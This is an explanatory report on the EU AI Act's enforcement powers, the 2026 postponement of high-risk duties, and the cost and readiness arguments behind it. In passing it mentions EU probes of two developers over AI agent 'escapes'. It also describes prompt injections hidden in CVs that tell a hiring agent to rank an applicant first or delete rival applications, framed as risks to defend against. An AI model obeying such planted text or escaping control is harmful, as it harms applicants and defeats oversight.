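Article 92 allows the AI Office to test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it has is insufficient or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office can ask for access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

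Article 93, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its basic duties. The Commission can also require the provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the provider offers there.

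The same article allows the Commission to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A withdrawal could also disable products that other companies have built on the model, so the Commission has a strong reason to try milder measures first.

The Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules for AI models, ignores a request for information, answers one misleadingly, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a required measure. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €300 million.

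artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* page gives 2 August 2025 as the start date for these fines and cites Article 113(b). That provision in fact excludes Article 101 from the early date, so the power to fine began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with Chapter V. The same company may therefore have two models with different deadlines, as compliancehub.wiki points out. The exception matters less each month, because developers keep replacing their older models.

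The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. That cannot be right, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received them. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breaches. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps as early as December, although officially it is still assessing their replies.

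### The AI Office as a supervisor of systems

The powers in Articles 91 to 93 concern models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems, the finished products that people use. The original Act gave the AI Office a role when one provider had made both the model and the system. The new Article 75 made the Office the only supervisor of such systems and extended the rule to cases where the model and the system were made by companies in the same group. It also gave the Office sole authority over AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, whoever made the model.

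National authorities keep four kinds of system even if the developer built them on its own model:

- systems related to products under Annex I, such as medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure
- certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide
- systems for the administration of justice

These exceptions apply only to the first rule, which covers systems built on a company's own model. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy regulator, supervises AI systems that EU institutions use.

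| Product | Supervisor of the model's provider | Supervisor of the system's provider |
|---|---|---|
| A model developer's own chatbot | AI Office | AI Office |
| A hiring agent from a model developer or its sister company | AI Office | AI Office |
| A hiring agent that a software firm builds on another company's model | AI Office | National authority |
| An assistant inside a very large platform, built on another company's model | AI Office | AI Office |
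| Medical device software that a developer builds on its own model | AI Office | National authority |

The Office's authority covers a system's users only if they belong to the same group as the provider. An employer that buys a hiring agent from a model developer answers to its national authority, while the developer answers to the AI Office. A national authority that suspects the developer of a breach cannot open a case against it, but can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. Under recital 32, scrutiny of systems built into very large platforms starts with the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act, but the Office can still enforce the AI Act afterwards.

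Articles 75a to 75d set out how the Office enforces the rules for the systems it supervises. It can ask a company for information by simple request, which the company may decline, or require the information by decision. It can also order the company to explain its system, give access to it and preserve data. Its officials can inspect remotely or enter business premises, where they may copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether it is necessary. The officials may enter only premises in the EU. If a developer's engineers all work in California, inspecting its European sales office may reveal little, and the power to demand data and access will matter more.

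A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the Office may make binding before closing the case. The Office can reopen the case if the company breaks those commitments or gave misleading information. Otherwise the Office sends the company its preliminary findings, and can then formally find that the company broke the rules, order it to correct the breach and impose a fine. The Office must publish these decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

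Periodic penalties put pressure on a company that refuses to cooperate or to obey a decision. The limit for each day is 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" in the previous financial year. "Average daily" more plausibly applies to both income and turnover, since the regulation requires the payments to be proportionate. Otherwise, as a literal reading would allow, the Office could take 5% of a year's turnover every day, and a company would owe more than its annual turnover within three weeks. On the more plausible reading, a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, would owe at most €5 million for each day of delay.

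These additions strengthen the supervision of systems but leave the powers over models unchanged. The AI Office can enter a developer's premises and impose daily penalties when it examines the company's chatbot, but not when it examines the safety testing of the underlying model. For that, it has to use the older powers to request information and evaluate the model. The separation may be less strict in practice, because Article 75a requires only that collected information be used for the purposes of the AI Act, so documents from an inspection of the chatbot could probably also serve as evidence about the model.

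### Staff for the new tasks

In the amending regulation, the new Article 64(3) requires that the AI Office receive enough resources to do its work effectively, and under recital 29, the Commission should provide enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Neither sets a figure, and both leave the EU's normal budget procedure unchanged, so they don't entitle the Office to any particular sum.

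Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the Office had more than 140 staff by June 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave the figures in reply to a member of Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules on advanced models. Virkkunen added that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Office can also draw on the Scientific Panel's 60 experts, and has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser.

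Forty people can read the leading developers' safety reports and question them closely. Repeating the developers' tests on each new model, as the signatories of the open letter want, would be much harder. The figures also date from before the Office's new responsibilities for systems took effect. It now has to supervise chatbots, agents and AI features on very large platforms, and from December 2027 it must also check the high-risk systems in its remit.

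### A hiring agent built on a powerful model

Suppose a software firm sells an agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates, books interviews and writes the rejections. The agent runs on a systemic-risk model that another company released in 2026. The AI Office can already demand test results from the model's developer and fine that company for inadequate safety work. The agent is a high-risk system under Annex III, but the duties for such systems don't apply to the firm that sells it until 2 December 2027.

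Supervising the model helps with weaknesses that every product built on it would share. For example, an applicant might hide a line of white text in a CV that instructs the agent to rank that application first. If the model's developer finds in adversarial testing that the model obeys such instructions, the developer can make it more resistant for all customers at once. The software firm also has a right to documentation on the model's capabilities and limits. If the developer withholds it, the firm can complain to the Commission through a channel the AI Office has set up for companies that build on others' models.

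The model rules offer much less protection against a fault in the agent itself. The agent might rank women who have taken career breaks below men with the same experience. The cause could lie in the model, in the firm's instructions to it, or in the past hiring decisions the firm used as examples. Chapter V covers only the model. Because systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, a developer might have to act if its model produced the same bias in thousands of hiring tools. It would then have to reduce the model's general tendency, but it would not have to check how this agent ranks applicants for this employer. The EU postponed the duties that would require the firm to examine its data for bias, log the agent's actions and let a recruiter override them.

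The model rules also do little to help an applicant whom the agent rejects. The AI Office's public complaint tool does not accept complaints about model providers' duties, according to Help Net Security. A complaint about the agent would go to a national authority, which cannot yet penalise the firm for breaching high-risk requirements. However, data protection and equality law already apply.

The firm would not normally take on the model developer's duties by adapting the model to recruitment. The Commission treats a company that modifies a model as a new model provider only in exceptional cases, and in its guidelines it suggests a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the firm would have to use more than 10²⁵ to modify it, far more than it needs to train an agent to read CVs.

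The result changes little if the model's developer sells the hiring agent itself. The AI Office then supervises both, and can inspect the developer's EU offices to investigate a banned practice, such as reading applicants' emotions in video interviews, or a failure to tell applicants that they are talking to a machine. But it cannot fault the agent for unrepresentative data or missing logs, because the duties on data and logging do not yet apply to the developer either.

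The amending regulation also tries to improve cooperation between the two companies. Article 25(4) now explicitly covers suppliers of AI models, which must agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Failure to do so can lead to a fine. Such an agreement would help the software firm find out whether a bias came from the model or from its own work, but the article is in the postponed part of the Act. Until it applies, the firm can demand only the general documentation under Article 53, unless its contract gives it more.

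The Act also does not directly address some questions about agents, such as who is responsible when an agent does something that neither the developer nor the firm foresaw. Before enforcement began, the European Commission described its thinking on agents as "only preliminary" and said it had invited bids for technical help in evaluating their safety.

Many high-risk systems do not use a general-purpose model. A bank may score loan applicants with a statistical formula trained only on its own repayment records, and a face-matching system may only compare faces. Such systems can wrongly deny someone a loan or identify the wrong suspect, but Chapter V places no duties on their developers.

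## How the EU came to agree on the delay

The EU took about eight months to postpone the high-risk rules, from the Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to the publication of the amending regulation on 24 July 2026. The AI Act had taken more than three years. Lawmakers hurried because the duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 unless a new law delaying them was in force by then.

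Companies and governments had been asking for a delay since the spring of 2025. They did not all want the same delay, and the Commission's answers changed over the year.

### Who asked for a pause in 2025

Some of the earliest pressure came from the United States. Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive" EU regulation in February 2025 (The Star, *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*, 2025). In April, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to object to the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models (Bertuzzi and Whitford, *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, 2025). According to MLex's *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice*, the US government also made a formal diplomatic request to pause the Act's implementation or at least correct its flaws.

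Inside the EU, Poland took the lead. It chaired the Council in the first half of 2025 and invited 13 industry associations to discuss simplifying digital law in April. The Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025) lists the suggestions Poland collected from stakeholders. One was to postpone a digital law if compliance tools such as standards were not available. This would "stop the clock", as the EU had just done for some sustainability rules. The document offered the idea only for further analysis. Four days later, on 6 June, the Polish secretary of state Dariusz Standerski promoted it to the other governments at a ministers' meeting in Luxembourg, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*.

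The ministers disagreed about a delay. Czechia wanted a two-year postponement of every provision that did not yet apply, as Andrews reported in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. Spain supported simplification but opposed pausing the deadlines. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was "very open" to reviewing the deadlines because the standards were late, according to Table.Media (2025). Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, made a similar complaint to the Swedish parliament that month, and in July asked the Commission's president for a grace period, according to MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025).

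Industry mostly wanted a broader pause than the one the EU eventually adopted. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Alphabet, Apple and Meta, asked for more time on the rules for general-purpose models. On 3 July the heads of 46 European companies and associations, including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa and Mistral, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause. *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*, from heise online, reports that they wanted it to cover both the high-risk duties and the rules for general-purpose models, which were due to begin a month later.

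A delay could therefore last until the missing tools were ready or for a period set in advance. Poland's deputy digital minister told MLex that any delay should be conditional on the tools being finalised, while Czechia wanted a set period. According to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*, the company heads asked for both a two-year delay and no enforcement until practical standards and guidance were in place.

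### The Commission's first answers

At the June meeting, the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were late. A month later, the day after the open letter, the Commission appeared to reject the idea. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters, "There is no grace period. There is no pause" (Foo, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*, 2025).

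Regnier argued that the deadlines were in the law. That was correct, since the Commission cannot change them on its own, but it left open whether the Commission would propose a new law. Another spokesperson said at about the same time that all options remained open for the planned package to simplify digital rules. Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, told Andrews that the messages were mixed because the Commission was "heavily divided".

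The case for pausing the model rules soon weakened. According to heise online, Virkkunen would consider a postponement only if the code of practice was not ready in time. The Commission published the code in July, before the model rules began to apply. The equivalent for high-risk systems, a set of standards, was still unfinished.

By September the Commission was speaking more cautiously. Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told a parliamentary committee that an overall moratorium was not on the table. Asked whether this also excluded a partial pause, he said only that the Commission wanted the rules to work in practice, according to IAPP's *European Commission outlines digital simplification plans at LIBE meeting*. In October Denmark, which by then chaired the Council, was still pressing for a pause. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, argued that there was no point in rules that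 companies could not comply with, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

The Financial Times reported on 7 November that the Commission planned to pause parts of the Act. A senior EU official told the newspaper that the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the Act, according to Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025). Anadolu Agency's *EU considers delay to landmark AI Act amid US, industry pressure* (2025) reported that the Commission had confirmed it was still considering a delay.

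It is hard to tell how much Washington influenced the decision. Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026) mentions considerable geopolitical pressure alongside the missing standards. But the April letter was about the code for general-purpose models, which the EU adopted while keeping the dates for those models. It postponed the rules for which European governments most often cited the lack of standards. The outcome therefore fits the European requests better than the American ones, although US pressure may have made any delay easier to propose.

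### The proposal of 19 November 2025

The Commission presented the delay as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several existing laws. According to TRT World, Virkkunen told reporters that the delay was meant to get the support tools in place first and was "not about backing down from the rules".

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) did not simply replace the old dates with later ones. It made the start of the high-risk duties depend on a trigger, which was to work as follows:

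1. The Commission would adopt a decision confirming that measures to support compliance were available.
2. The duties would begin six months after that decision for Annex III systems, and twelve months after it for Annex I systems.
3. If no decision came in time, the duties would begin anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

For example, if the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the tools were ready, the maker of a CV-ranking tool would have had to comply from 1 September 2027, and the maker of safety software for lifts from 1 March 2028. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the deadline for the CV tool, because the final deadline would have come before the six months ended.

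The mechanism resembled the Polish idea of linking a delay to the missing tools, with a time limit added. But the proposal did not define "ready" precisely. According to its preamble, the support measures "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts itself) and Commission guidelines. The Commission could perhaps have started the countdown based on its own guidelines, before the standards bodies had finished, but it could also have waited for a complete set of standards.

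The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment, the study that normally compares the options for a major proposal. It argued that the amendments were technical and that there were no alternatives worth testing. For the delay, however, a shorter postponement was an obvious alternative, as were the fixed dates that Parliament and the Council later chose. The Commission did publish a staff paper on the expected effects, and estimated that the whole proposal could save between €297 million and €433 million.

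The Commission had also consulted widely, though mostly on digital rules in general. Three consultations in spring 2025 drew 718 responses, a call for evidence that autumn drew 513, and 106 smaller companies answered a separate survey. The Commission reported that respondents broadly supported making the rules simpler to apply, but differed somewhat over particular measures. This suggests that many found the rules burdensome, but it does not show that they supported this particular mechanism.

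### Why lawmakers replaced the trigger with fixed dates

In March 2026, Parliament replaced the trigger in its version of the text with fixed dates "to ensure predictability and legal certainty", according to the press release reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final regulation keeps fixed dates, and its recital 40 also mentions legal certainty.

The trigger would have made planning difficult for providers, investors and customers. A provider of an Annex III system might have had only six months' notice of its deadline to finish its risk management, documentation and conformity assessment, possibly using standards that had only just appeared. A cautious company would have had to prepare for the earliest plausible date, while a competitor could have bet on the latest one.

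The fixed dates, December 2027 and August 2028, are the final deadlines the Commission had proposed. Under the trigger, the duties could have begun earlier. Parliament and the Council therefore gave companies the longest delay available under the Commission's plan and gave up the chance of an earlier start, which depended on how soon the standards and other tools were ready.

Fixed dates also changed companies' incentives. Under the trigger, late tools would have postponed the duties, up to the final deadline, so a company that wanted more time had a reason to welcome slow drafting. Now late tools only leave companies less time to use them before the duties apply. In recital 40 the European Union tells the Commission to have the supporting measures in place "in due time", but the Commission faces no penalty if it doesn't.

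The time limit also addressed a concern that Michael McNamara, Parliament's negotiator, had raised in 2025. According to IAPP, he considered a delay acceptable but feared that the Act would lose the momentum it needed to work if the delay was long. The Commission accepted the change. In *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), it welcomed the "clear implementation timeline" but still gave the readiness of standards as the reason for the new dates.

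### The positions of March 2026 and the talks

Before Parliament and the Council can negotiate, each has to settle its own position. Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees approved a draft on 18 March 2026, and the full Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45.

Hogan Lovells notes that the Commission's draft did not include the ban on nudification apps and AI-made child sexual abuse material, and that both institutions wanted to add it.

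The rules for products were harder to agree on. Parliament wanted the AI Act's obligations to be less strict for products already covered by their own safety laws, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). Hogan Lovells describes the overlap between the AI Act and those laws as contentious throughout the process, and says the final deal simplified the product rules less than earlier proposals would have.

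SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mentions that the negotiators failed to reach a deal in April. The dispute over products is the most likely cause, since the institutions already agreed on the new ban and there was little opposition to the delay itself. The two sides then had about three months before the old deadline to settle the text, have lawyers check it in the EU's 24 official languages, and put it to a vote in both institutions.

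They reached agreement at the next attempt. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* (2026) called the deal a surprise. Sources differ on the date because the session ran past midnight. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives 6 May, while Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) gives the early hours of 7 May.

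The negotiators exempted machinery from most of the AI Act and left AI requirements for machinery to the machinery rules. Other products, such as toys and medical devices, stayed under the Act, but the Commission may limit the Act's duties where they duplicate product rules. The table compares the Commission's proposal with the resulting regulation.

| Subject | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Amending regulation, July 2026 |
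|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | 6 or 12 months after a Commission decision, with final deadlines | Fixed dates, identical to those final deadlines |
| AI literacy | Duty moves from companies to the Commission and member states | Companies keep a weaker duty |
| Annex III systems that providers consider exempt from high-risk status | No registration | Registration with fewer details |
| Sensitive data used to correct bias | Allowed where necessary | Allowed where strictly necessary |
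| Extra time to mark AI-generated content, for older systems | 6 months | 4 months |
| The AI Office's powers over AI systems | The Commission would define them later | The regulation sets out the main powers |
| AI-made intimate images without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No new ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Machinery | Directly under the AI Act | Mainly under the machinery rules |

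Parliament and the Council thus accepted the Commission's delay almost unchanged in length, but reversed or softened several of its other cuts.

### From the deal to the Official Journal

The agreement of May was provisional, and became law in these steps:

| Date in 2026 | Step | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Member states' ambassadors confirm the deal | – | – | – |
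| 2 June | Parliament's two committees approve it | 93 | 4 | 15 |
| 16 June | The full Parliament adopts it | 423 | 57 | 174 |
| 29 June | The Council adopts it | – | – | – |
| 8 July | Parliament and the Council sign the regulation | – | – | – |
| 24 July | The EU publishes it in the Official Journal | – | – | – |
| 27 July | It enters into force | – | – | – |

Support in the full Parliament fell by 146 votes between March and June, but only 12 more members voted against. Abstentions rose from 23 to 174. More than three quarters of these came from three groups on the right: the European Conservatives and Reformists, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations. All three thought the simplification did not go far enough, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Patriots for Europe also asked Parliament to reject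 the deal, but lost by 468 votes to 135.

The Greens and The Left saw no need to reopen the Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", but the two groups voted differently. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 35 of the 46 Green members who took part voted for the deal, while 31 of the 41 from The Left voted against it. Both groups welcomed the ban on nudification apps, which was in the same text as the delay. Members could not vote for one without the other, so the 423 votes in favour overstate support for the delay itself.

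The deadline also made it risky to vote against the deal. If Parliament had rejected the text in June, the EU would have had less than seven weeks to negotiate and adopt another. The old dates would then probably have taken effect, an awkward result for members who objected that the text did too little for companies. Abstaining let them register that objection without bringing back the August deadline.

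### What would have happened on 2 August

The original Article 113 remained law until the amending regulation entered into force, even after the political agreement and Parliament's vote. If the regulation had not entered into force in time, a company launching a new CV-ranking tool on 3 August 2026 would have needed a finished conformity assessment, although lawmakers had already agreed to delay that requirement until December 2027.

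Authorities could have chosen not to enforce the duties for a while. Eduardo Ustaran, a partner at Hogan Lovells, told Andrews in 2025 that data protection authorities had done this after two court rulings changed the rules for sending personal data abroad. But authorities in 27 countries would each have had to decide how lenient to be, and a company relying on their leniency would still have been breaking the law.

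The institutions therefore gave priority to the high-risk dates, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026) notes. They made mainly technical changes to the text after May, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and shortened the wait between publication and entry into force. An EU regulation normally enters into force on the twentieth day after publication, but this one set the third day, 27 July, which was six days before the old deadline. With the normal wait, it would have entered into force on 13 August, and the original duties for Annex III systems would have applied for eleven days.

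## The case that firms lacked the means to comply

Parliament and the Council gave their reasons for the delay in the preamble to the amending regulation. In recital 2, the European Union attributes "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected" to late standards and late preparation by national authorities. Recital 40 adds that these delays could have raised costs so much that they did "not justify maintaining" the original date. The Commission, most of Parliament and industries such as banking support the delay on the same grounds. Their argument has four steps:

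1. Companies normally show that a product meets EU law by following harmonised standards.
2. The standards for high-risk AI were late, and so were the Commission's guidelines and many national authorities.
3. Without these tools, companies pay more to comply, and two companies may interpret the same duty differently.
4. The duties should therefore begin only after companies have had time to use the tools.

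Hardly anyone disputes that the tools for compliance were late. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline of 31 August 2025 for the standards, and that many member states missed their own deadline for naming authorities. Most companies could not work from the drafts either, because six of the seven main draft standards were still confidential in early 2026, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

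In the Commission's spring 2025 consultation, 62 companies developing AI, or 77.5% of those that answered, named the lack of standards, guidance and similar tools as their main obstacle. Among smaller firms in a separate survey, however, 30% had trouble working out which rules applied to them, and only 18% mentioned access to standards or guidance. A standard on data quality would not help a firm that does not know whether its product is high-risk.

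Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* explains that software that assesses whether a person is creditworthy is high-risk, unless it serves to detect financial fraud. But it was unclear which of banks' credit models count as AI. The Association of German Banks reads the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 as excluding the regressions, or simple statistical formulas, that banks have long used in credit checks. In November 2025 the Commission was still planning an expert workshop on whether credit assessment systems meet the Act's definition of AI. A bank that began to comply early could therefore have spent months documenting a model that the Act does not cover.

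The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) called the Act's timeline "always extremely ambitious" and supported a delay for Annex III systems. The European Central Bank (2026) noted that banks increasingly rely on high-risk and general-purpose AI, and considered a streamlined framework essential for them to comply with both the AI Act and banking law. By June, banks were welcoming the delay, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026).

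### Uneven results without standards

Suppose two vendors of CV-ranking tools each have to decide whether their training data are "sufficiently representative". One compares results for men and women. The other also checks age, ethnicity and career breaks, at several times the cost. Both can defend their choice under Article 10, but without a standard that gives them the same test, neither knows which choice an authority in another country will accept.

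Some evidence suggests that companies get inconsistent answers when they look for help. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 tools meant to tell companies what the Act requires. They described six invented cases, including a CV-screening system, to eight of the tools and analysed the 48 resulting reports. Many reports gave a risk level without establishing the facts behind it, or repeated the legal duty without guidance on how to meet it. Coverage was weakest for some of the most technical duties, such as data governance and cybersecurity. The researchers warn that companies relying on these tools may wrongly believe they comply.

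The study shows the difficulty small firms face without lawyers. It is weaker evidence for the delay, because it tested free online tools rather than companies' actual compliance work. Better guidance might also have solved much of the problem without new deadlines.

### The competitiveness argument

Many supporters also argue that regulation holds European companies back. They rely mainly on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. The report named the AI Act among the laws that create regulatory uncertainty and could exclude EU companies from innovation, according to Board Agenda's *Draghi calls for a pause on EU AI Act* (2025). European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called the report a roadmap for the Commission's work, according to the Commission's *One year after Draghi report* (2025).

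Two months before the Commission's proposal, Draghi (2025) called for a pause in the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks" in a speech titled *Mario Draghi in Brussels*. He said the Act's first rules had "landed without major complications".

Recital 40 justifies the delay by the lack of finished standards, while Draghi wanted a pause until the drawbacks of the rules were better understood. Those drawbacks will mostly become visible once companies have to follow the rules, so a pause delays much of the evidence he wanted. Companies that comply early or use regulatory sandboxes can supply only some of it. Draghi also cited research that the EU's data protection law had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20% compared with American ones. That figure concerns a different law and cannot be applied to the AI Act's high-risk duties.

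The delay is also part of a wider programme to cut red tape, whose targets include a 35% reduction in the administrative burden on small and medium-sized companies. The Commission did not calculate how much the digital omnibus would contribute to that target. The AI savings are small beside those from other packages. The European Commission's *Progress on simplification* (2025) puts the expected savings from simpler sustainability rules at €4.5 billion, more than ten times the Commission's highest estimate for the AI changes.

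### What the Commission's estimates measure

In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission estimated that a high-risk system would cost its provider at most about €10,000 in compliance work. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500 for some systems. The estimate assumes the company already follows standard business procedures, so a start-up with no documented testing would probably pay more. It also leaves out duties that lawmakers added later. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that there were "no reliable calculations" of the Act's costs, because most of it did not yet apply.

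Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom (2026), found that 93% of the German companies affected by the Act expected the effort of complying to be rather high or very high. Bitkom (2025), in charts that appear to come from the same survey of 604 companies, reported that 56% saw more drawbacks than benefits in the Act. Neither result is in euros, so neither can replace the Commission's figure.

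The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) projects yearly savings of €297–433 million, with a breakdown in the staff document.

| Proposed change | Calculation | Saving per year | Outcome in the final regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later high-risk duties | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million | Adopted, with fixed dates |
| AI literacy duty moves from companies to public bodies | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million | Companies keep a weaker duty |
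| Less documentation for companies just above the SME limit | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million | Eased where appropriate |
| No registration for exempt Annex III systems | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 | Registration with fewer details |
| More supervision by the AI Office | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million | Adopted, with exceptions |

The later dates account for between 23% and 47% of the total estimated saving. More than half comes from removing the AI literacy duty. Parliament and the Council did not remove it, so companies will save less than the headline figure. The literacy estimate was also rough because the Commission assumed an average cost of €1,000 for every company with ten or more employees that uses AI. The 1,250 companies in the third row seem to be a mistake. The Commission said 41% of larger companies use AI but apparently left this out of the calculation.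 Including it gives about 520 companies and a saving of about €1 million, which barely changes the total.

The saving from later dates depends on how much more companies would pay to comply without standards. The Commission put the increase at 34%, based on a survey of the AI Pact, a group of companies that had promised to meet some of the Act's requirements early. Of those who answered the question, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13.33% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 26.67% expected a rise of 20–50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure.

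The Commission does not show how it averaged these answers. But taking 80%, 65% and 35% for the three groups, and zero for the companies that gave no figure, produces its result:

0.20 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35 + 0.40 × 0 ≈ 34

If so, the Commission treated "don't know" as "no increase", which makes the estimate too low. Leaving out the companies that answered "don't know" raises the average to about 57% and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million a year. The survey also had only 44 respondents, and the percentages fit only if 15 or 30 of them answered this question, so nine or eighteen companies gave a figure. Those companies were predicting their costs and had an interest in a delay.

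The Commission applied this percentage to its 2021 estimate that providers of high-risk systems would together pay up to €200–600 million a year with standards in place. The resulting estimate covers only the extra cost of complying without standards. It leaves out the ordinary compliance costs that companies can put off until the duties begin, and any harm to people who go without the Act's protection in the meantime. The Commission accepted that the delay could postpone benefits for fundamental rights, and judged this proportionate without putting a value on it.

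The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) announced much larger savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but for the whole digital package, including changes to cookie banners and cloud contracts. Postponing the high-risk deadlines accounts for at most 15% of the package's yearly savings for businesses. The €5 billion also includes every yearly saving three times, which makes little sense for the postponement because the extra cost of complying without standards ends when the standards become available, whether or not the EU has postponed the duties.

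Even the highest of these estimates, a saving of €204 million, is too small to make much difference to Europe's competitiveness. It equals about 0.03% of the €791 billion in value that the EU's information and communication technology sector added in 2022. The competitiveness argument therefore depends on the claim that less uncertainty leads companies to invest more and launch products sooner. This is plausible, but the Commission did not estimate the effect.

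### How ready companies were

Several surveys suggest that many companies would have missed the August 2026 deadline:

- In 2024, Deloitte found that 48.6% of the German companies it surveyed had not yet prepared intensively for the Act.
- In 2025, 64% of companies using AI had taken few or no measures, according to a survey by CRIF, EY and Business Circle that Vienna.at reported.
- In April 2026, Vision Compliance (2026) announced that 78% of the organisations it had assessed had taken no meaningful steps.

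These percentages do not form a trend, because the surveys covered different companies and used different questions. Vision Compliance counted its own clients, and it gains from alarming results because it sells compliance advice. *EU AI Act Readiness* (2026), a screening of 50 European AI companies, found that 96% had no public position on the Act, but it used only public information, so it would miss any company that prepared without announcing it.

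By contrast, an EY survey found that more than 70% of medium and large companies in Poland were taking action to comply, 13 percentage points more than a year earlier, according to Poland Insight's *Companies in Poland Accelerate Adaptation to the AI Act* (2026). "Taking action" may mean little more than listing the AI systems in use, but these companies had still found something useful to do before the standards were finished.

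None of the surveys shows that companies prepared slowly because standards were missing. When Deloitte did its survey, the standards were not yet overdue and the deadline was almost two years away, so many companies may simply have been putting the work off. By 2026 some were probably waiting for the delay. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warned them that relying on a proposal was "a poor compliance bet", but the delay was later adopted.

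### Whether companies needed the standards

The Commission concedes that standards are voluntary and that a company can comply without them, which critics can use to answer the supporters' first step. The duties have been public since the Act was published in July 2024. Nannini and colleagues used them to work out a twelve-step compliance plan for AI agents while most of the standards were confidential. They reasoned, for example, that the Act's cybersecurity requirement means something other than the language model must limit an agent's permissions. A hiring agent that reads a hidden instruction to delete rival applications should then be unable to delete them, whatever the model outputs.

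Supporters can reply that the Act specifies what a company must do but often not how much. A vendor can build a system that keeps logs without waiting for a standard, but if it picks its own accuracy threshold, it risks not complying. Nannini and colleagues also conclude that some high-risk agents cannot currently meet the requirements because their behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace. Standards alone would not make those changes traceable.

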